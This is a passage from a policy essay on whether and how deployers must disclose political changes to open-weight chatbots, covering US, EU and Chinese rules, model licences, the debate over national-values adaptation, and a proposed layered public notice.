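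A less familiar California law goes further. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data on their websites, including who supplied or owns the datasets and how the datasets serve the system's purpose. Anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, which can include fine-tuning it if that materially changes how it performs. The law covers state and local agencies as well as companies.

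On a natural reading, the law would require the example company to describe its 40 million tokens of border material. The law is the nearest thing the United States has to a public duty to disclose political fine-tuning, and applying it requires no calculation of computing power. But the company could easily avoid being candid by describing the data as "texts on international affairs" that "improve regional knowledge". It could also argue that new opinions about one border do not materially change the system's performance. The law doesn't cover system prompts, because they involve no training data.

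The Foreign Agents Registration Act could also apply if a foreign government is involved. It requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register, and to label the material they distribute on its behalf. If the government in the border dispute had asked the company for the slant, the company might have to do both. It is unsettled how the labelling rule applies to answers a chatbot writes on demand.

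### How far the First Amendment allows compelled notices

Any American law requiring more disclosure would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services in advertising, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Whether the information is "uncontroversial" has mattered a great deal in later cases, such as *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion.

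A case about social media is more relevant to chatbots. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the requirement made companies take positions on contested political questions.

A rule requiring the example company to publish "We fine-tuned Llama 3 on 40 million tokens of text about the border" would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. It probably could not be required to publish "This chatbot is biased towards one side", because it could sincerely dispute that statement. Courts could go either way on a notice such as "We changed this model's answers about the border", which states a fact about the company's own conduct but concerns a controversial subject.

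Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training-data law, arguing in part that it compels speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. A federal executive order, also from December 2025, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that compel disclosures in ways that would violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it can lead to lawsuits that might overturn the law.

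The First Amendment does not require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself, so a federal agency may generally present its own policy as right, including through a chatbot. But Congress regularly bars agencies from spending federal money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda", which government auditors interpret to include purely partisan material and material that hides its official source. A chatbot under the government's own name does not hide its source, but answers written to help one party could still break this rule.

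### China's rules on content and registration

In China, the state regulates the political defaults of AI services. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, a service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites secession or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The example company could not lawfully offer the public in mainland China a chatbot that supports Taiwan's independence, while presenting Taiwan as part of China would be what the rules require.

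The company would also need a security assessment before launch, and would have to file details of its algorithms, if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* traces this approach to earlier rules for recommendation algorithms. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it. Chinese regulators may therefore learn much more about a political fine-tune than European or American regulators do, although they use the information to check that the politics are acceptable.

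Technical standards turn the content duties into tests. Under a February 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, companies should keep one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and image, so a company cannot comply by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. A national standard followed. In the introduction to its translation of the 2024 document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

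Since September 2025, China has required services to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The internet regulator also tells companies to display the name and registration number of the model behind an AI product. Users can therefore look up which registered model an app relies on. Neither EU nor American law generally guarantees this. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and registers the result may be able to display its own model's name, and no rule requires it to disclose which political answers it changed.

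The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad, which regulators can have blocked. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. They also don't apply to a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek for Malaysians. If that company's chatbot repeats Beijing's position on Xinjiang, as NurAI did, Chinese law did not require the company to build it that way, though the law may have shaped the model before the company downloaded it.

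Publishing weights abroad has been largely free of such controls, but that may change. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive models in China. This could reduce the supply of strong Chinese base models, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

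### What model licences require

The licence on an open-weight model may require a deployer to credit the developer or say that it changed the files. This licence is often the only rule that requires a private company to name its base model publicly.

| Licence | Example | What the deployer must do | Does it cover a chatbot on the deployer's own servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the copyright notice | No, only copies of the files |
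| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3 | Keep existing notices and mark changed files as changed | No, only copies of the files |
| Gemma terms | Gemma 3 | Pass on Google's terms and mark changed files as changed | Yes, hosted services count as distribution |
| Llama licence | Llama 3.3 | Display "Built with Llama", and begin a derivative model's name with "Llama" | Yes |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | Display "Kimi K2.5" in the user interface | Yes, above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |

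The fourth column matters most in the example, because the company keeps its modified files and gives the public only a chat window. It would not have to credit anyone if it started from Qwen3, but if it started from Llama 3.3, it would have to display "Built with Llama", so users would at least know where to find a model for comparison. Rakuten, by contrast, published its model's files, so the MIT terms did apply to it.

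Even the strictest of these terms is about credit. Apache 2.0 requires people to note that they changed a file, but not whether they changed the model's politics or compressed it to save memory. The right to enforce a licence belongs to the developer who owns the copyright, so Meta or Alibaba might sue over a missing credit, but a citizen misled by a model about a border has no claim under the licence.

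### Who must tell whom what

A private company that follows every rule in the table below could still hide the model's political slant from European or American users. Government buyers and Chinese regulators get the fullest disclosures, while the public usually learns only that it is talking to an AI.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What they must disclose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbot provider to users | That they are dealing with an AI | The base model and any slant |
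| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model provider to regulators, business customers and the public | Technical documents and a training-data summary, with open-source exemptions | Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines to the Commission and the public | Yearly assessment of risks, including to elections | Smaller services and most stand-alone chatbots |
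| US budget office memorandum | Vendor to federal agency | Four basic items; prompts, filters and fine-tuning if the agency asks | The public, and models under free open-source licences |
| US Department of Energy clause | Contractor to the department | Material changes in advance; modifications to third-party models on request | The public, and most national laboratories |
| US consumer deception law | Seller to consumers | Enough to keep its own claims from misleading them | Silence, vague claims and government chatbots |
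| California training-data law | Developer or substantial modifier to the public | A summary of training data, including fine-tuning data | System prompts, filters and vague descriptions |
| House committees' recommendations (not law) | To be settled in legislation | Model provenance and a list of components | Political changes to a model whose origin is known |
| China's generative AI rules | Service provider to regulators and users | Security assessment and algorithm filing to regulators; AI labels and the registered model's name to users | Which political answers the provider changed; services outside mainland China |
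| Model licences | Deployer to users or recipients of the files | Credit to the developer, and sometimes a note that files changed | The purpose of the change, and often any hosted chatbot |

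## When adapting a model to national values calls for public notice

The purpose of a political change partly determines whether a deployer ought to tell users about it, even where no law requires disclosure. Some people see adapting a model to national values as correcting a foreign bias, and others see it as censorship.

### The argument for national defaults

Pakistan's information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, argued in November 2026 that imported models already reflect somebody's values. She likened their answers to the views of a young white man in California and warned that Pakistani children were absorbing ideas from outside their culture, according to Dunya News' *Foreign AI could threaten cultural, religious identity*. "Who is curating this reality for all of us?" she asked. On this view, a country that uses an imported model unchanged still gets political defaults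 chosen by people abroad.

Some evidence supports the claim about values. FWD50's *Does Canada need sovereign AI?* (2025) describes a Cornell University study in which researchers told ChatGPT to answer ten questions from an international values survey as an average person. Its answers matched Western, Protestant and secular values.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI, says that India exports data and imports intelligence, as it once exported cotton and imported cloth, and risks becoming a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Sarvam sells Indian models, so he has an interest in the conclusion. So does the chipmaker Nvidia, which Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* calls a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea that countries should own their AI.

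Much of this argument does not require changing a model's politics. An Indian company can keep its data at home by running an unaltered open-weight model on Indian servers. Language is also a separate matter from politics. The founder of Egune AI, which builds models for Mongolian, told a columnist for the Taipei Times (2025) that foreign companies ignored Mongolia because its market was too small. Ukraine's national model is similarly meant to make up for how little Ukrainian there is in current AI tools, according to the OECD's *National Large Language Model* (2026).

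The best reply to the claim about values is that a government may not represent its country's values either. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, notes that one language no longer corresponds to one country, and that states long used language to build a nation. Khawaja's question about who is curating reality applies to a ministry as much as to a company in California. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, defines sovereignty differently, as the freedom to make smart choices. She recommends choosing AI for its capabilities rather than its origin, according to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026).

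### Different answers for different publics

Researchers on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI reflect the variety of human values, also doubt that one set of defaults can suit everyone. Developers usually train chat models towards the average preferences of their raters. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this erases legitimate differences between groups. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three alternatives, summarised by Kazeev and Phan in *Position* (2026). A model can present the range of reasonable views, give each view as often as people in a population hold it, or adopt a particular perspective when someone steers it to.

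A single national default is in some tension with this research. If averaging the world's preferences erases the differences between countries, averaging Malaysia's erases the differences between its Muslims, Buddhists, Christians and Hindus. The argument works better for a product people choose for its values, such as a religious chatbot, than for one a ministry gives to everybody.

Kazeev and Phan object to adapting models to every value people hold. They calculate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality, so a model faithful to local opinion would have to reject it there too. They write that a system reproducing every population's prejudices does not abolish bias but "gives bias a menu". They would hold every model to the same minimum standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, and allow variation between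 cultures only above that minimum.

Critics reply that this minimum is a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition, but argue that accuracy depends on facts, not opinion. Their argument is convincing for a question such as whether the police arrested a journalist. It is much less help in deciding whether a chatbot should recommend repentance to a gay user, because an accurate and lawful answer can still do harm.

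### Censorship, and whether anyone can undo it

Colville and colleagues at the China Media Project make the most direct case against state adaptation. They argue that locally adapted models help governments control information on a scale that was never possible with the internet alone. They point out that when the Malaysian chatbot NurAI answered a gay user, it left out rights that have historically challenged the state.

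A government can answer that democracies require omissions too. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", for example, people can have some search results about themselves removed. Kazeev and Phan accept such omissions if the company interprets the law as narrowly as it can and discloses what it did. They treat a law that compels a model to state a falsehood differently, because no honest answer can comply with it.

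An elected government can also argue that it has a better right than a foreign company to set political defaults. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes this kind of claim easier to assess. It separates the question of whether a system pursues the right objectives from the question of what gave someone the right to set them, and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority. The best argument for public notice is that people cannot accept or reject a setting they have never heard of, and it holds whichever side is right about the values.

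Defenders of open weights reply that a state's changes to a model are never final, because others can alter the model as easily as a government can. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation goes further in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), arguing that a dissident's only safe way to use AI is to run a model on her own laptop, since a company that runs a closed model can read her questions and governments can demand them. Human-rights campaigners can therefore oppose state censorship and still support open-weight models, even though these models make such censorship easier.

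Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, agrees with part of this. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning them. He mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build very powerful models and use them for repression, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights.

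### Who can switch models

The freedom to alter a model helps only people who can exercise it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. Retraining a model is harder than running one, and none of the "uncensored" Chinese models that Colville and colleagues tested was entirely free of the Chinese government's influence.

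Most people can switch by opening a different chatbot, which takes seconds if they have an open internet connection and suspect a problem. That doesn't help someone who has to use a ministry's assistant to claim a benefit, or who lives where the state blocks foreign services. Governments can also remove an alternative quickly. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok within weeks of xAI releasing a feature that let users make sexualised images of women and children, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. Those bans had a strong justification, but a government could use the same power against a chatbot that criticised it.

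Organisations have more options, though fewer than the number of published models suggests. Three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American enterprises use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for a model developer. Free weights can also create dependence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give models away and sell the services around them.

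Governments have the widest choice. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three options: buying a service, building a model domestically, or combining the two for different uses. Even a ministry that can change suppliers is still choosing on behalf of every citizen who uses its chatbot.

### Five tests for a case

Five questions help to judge whether a particular change is acceptable and how much notice it needs.

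1. **Does it concern values or established facts?** Kazeev and Phan treat a dispute as a legitimate difference of values if no outside evidence settles it and neither side needs a false or misleading statement. Growth against conservation passes. A border dispute is usually mixed, because evidence can show who administers an island but not who ought to.
2. **Does it shield people in power from criticism?** Paired questions about the leaders of several countries can show this. A chatbot that declines to insult anyone is applying a general rule, whereas one that protects only its own president is not.
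3. **Do users know about it?** A press release does not count if the people who use the chatbot never see it.
4. **Do they have an alternative?** *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that whoever sets a model's rules can, in principle, coerce its users, but that actual coercion depends on background conditions. Whether users can go elsewhere is an obvious one.
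5. **Can outsiders check it?** At a minimum, they need to know the base model and be able to put questions to the altered one.

The table applies the tests to NurAI's religious guidance and to DeepSeek-R1-Safe, the version of R1 that Huawei altered to meet Chinese content rules.

| Test | NurAI's religious guidance | DeepSeek-R1-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Values or facts | Mostly values, though its list of rights was incomplete | Both, because it blocks whole political subjects |
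| Shields the powerful | Little sign of it, apart from the missing rights | Yes; the rules it follows protect the state's image and political system |
| Users know | Yes; Zetrix advertises it | Huawei announced it, but people using a service that runs it may not know |
| Alternative | Yes; Malaysians can use other chatbots | Few within the law, since public services in China follow the same rules |
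| Outsiders can check | Only by asking questions, since the weights are unpublished | Only with the altered files; the published success rates come from the project |

NurAI's religious guidance does fairly well on the tests, and a fuller notice would fix most of its problems. Its answers about China do badly because they repeat one government's account of Xinjiang, shield that government from criticism, and come without any warning. The tests therefore have to apply to each change separately rather than to the whole product. If Zetrix merely inherited these answers from its base model, it has no deliberate change to announce, but naming that model would still have given users a reason for caution.

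Huawei was open about what it had changed, but the resulting model still keeps people from discussing their rulers. Public notice makes a change easier to contest, but the change may still be unacceptable.

The amount of notice should depend on the change. Any deployer that offers the public a chatbot should name its base model and disclose any deliberate change to its political answers. If the change removes facts or protects people in power, each affected answer should also carry a notice, because users can't tell from a general statement which fact is missing. A notice does not excuse a false statement. A deployer that has only improved a model's Malay, with no political aim, needs to name the base model and describe the language training.

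### What a useful notice would contain

Several published proposals cover parts of such a notice. Colville and colleagues want the EU to amend its AI Act to make companies prominently name the model they started from. They argue that this would cost developers nothing extra, and adding a single line of text would indeed cost very little.

Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would break down a system's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social views, and list possible sources of bias, including the training data and the people who built and tested the system. A system would have separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open what the label should include and who should decide.

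Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, also reject a neutral standard and recommend asking what position a model's answers come from. They find that deployers rarely publish a statement of their systems' overall position. They also distinguish between the position of a system's makers, the behaviour the makers intended, and the behaviour that resulted, which can differ greatly. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, meant to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people, so a notice that gave only their aim would have misled readers.

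The example below is for an invented ministry that runs a chatbot to explain its position on a border. The figures are also invented.

| Item | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-8B, with the exact version | Find the reference model |
| Kind of change | System prompt and document collection; no retraining | Know which parts to examine |
| Purpose | To explain the government's legal position on the border | Judge whether the aim is proper |
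| Who asked for it | The foreign ministry; a named contractor did the work | Know who must answer for it |
| System prompt | The full text | Run it on the original model and compare |
| Before-and-after results | Of 200 border questions in each official language, the original gave only the government's claim on 12% and the chatbot on 71% | See the size of the change and repeat the test |
| Date of last change | 3 November 2026, with all earlier versions | Connect a change in the answers to a change in the system |

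The results should cover every language the service offers. When Colville and colleagues asked NurAI about an area that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all claim, it named different owners depending on the language of the question. The deployer should also publish its test questions and grading method, and let an outsider add new questions.

The date of a change is of little use unless readers can also see the earlier versions. In July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction encouraging Grok to make politically incorrect claims, added a milder version three days later, and three days after that told Grok not to rely on Elon Musk's stated beliefs. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, traced these changes through xAI's published prompts.

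Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users, of whom 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. The most popular time to receive the information was on first use (60%), followed by updates and on request in the settings (55% each). Users most often preferred a summary in a new chat and the complete prompt in the settings.

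These answers suggest a layered notice. A single sentence could appear on first use: "This assistant runs on Qwen3 and presents the foreign ministry's position on the border." The seven items would be one click away, and a short message would tell users when something changed. The survey was small and recorded only what people said they wanted, so it doesn't show how many would click.

### Objections

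American companies could object that a required notice compels them to speak. American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to state plain facts than a duty to admit bias, so the items about the base model, the kind of change and the date are easier to defend. A score on an ideological scale is more vulnerable, because a company can dispute the scale. Fisher and colleagues, who propose such a label, warn that badly drafted rules could infringe companies' free speech. The ministry's table avoids some of this difficulty by reporting counts from a published test and leaving readers to decide whether the counts amount to bias.

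Publishing a system prompt might also reveal trade secrets or help people get round safeguards. Even users who want transparency take these concerns seriously. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 72.5% accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing prompts, and more than half accepted the risk of misuse. Respondents were less sympathetic to protecting a company's brand. A deployer could publish only the instructions that affect political answers, but readers would have to trust its selection. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the whole prompt and confirm that the deployer hadn't withheld any political instructions.

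Most ordinary users don't read notices. In experiments, labels that only identified a text as AI-written barely reduced its influence. Notices are more useful to journalists, auditors and procurement officers, who can use them to test the service and tell everyone else what they find. A single software developer discovered that a line was missing from xAI's published prompts. But people like this may never check a small town's chatbot, so a short warning on the affected answers is still worthwhile.

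A badly designed rule could also discourage improvements. Colville and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to limit retraining, because those that substantially retrain a model take on heavier duties. Requiring a notice only for altered models would have a similar effect, since it would burden a company that removed censorship from DeepSeek but not one that offered DeepSeek unchanged. Requiring every public chatbot to name its base model and keeping the rest of the notice short would both reduce that problem.

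The objection that governments will exempt themselves is harder to answer. The governments with the most to hide also write the rules, and a state that wants its chatbot to protect its leaders is unlikely to publish that instruction. Democracies can reduce the problem by making the contractor responsible for giving notice, or by giving an audit office or parliamentary committee the right to see whatever the public cannot. Elsewhere, the main check is that outsiders can compare a state's chatbot with the public base model without the state's permission, provided they can access the chatbot and work out which model it uses.

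A public notice rule can't be enforced on private copies of a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints. For a notice rule, the chokepoints are probably app stores, hosting companies, government contracts and businesses that serve the public. A dissident who alters a model on her own laptop misleads nobody, and making her register it could put her in danger. The duty to give notice should therefore begin when someone offers a model to others.

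Anonymous uploaders could still avoid giving public notice. They can slant a model, publish it under a neutral name and leave the description blank. A company that later builds a chatbot on that model can't disclose a purpose it doesn't know, but before launch it can compare the model's answers with the original model's and publish any differences.
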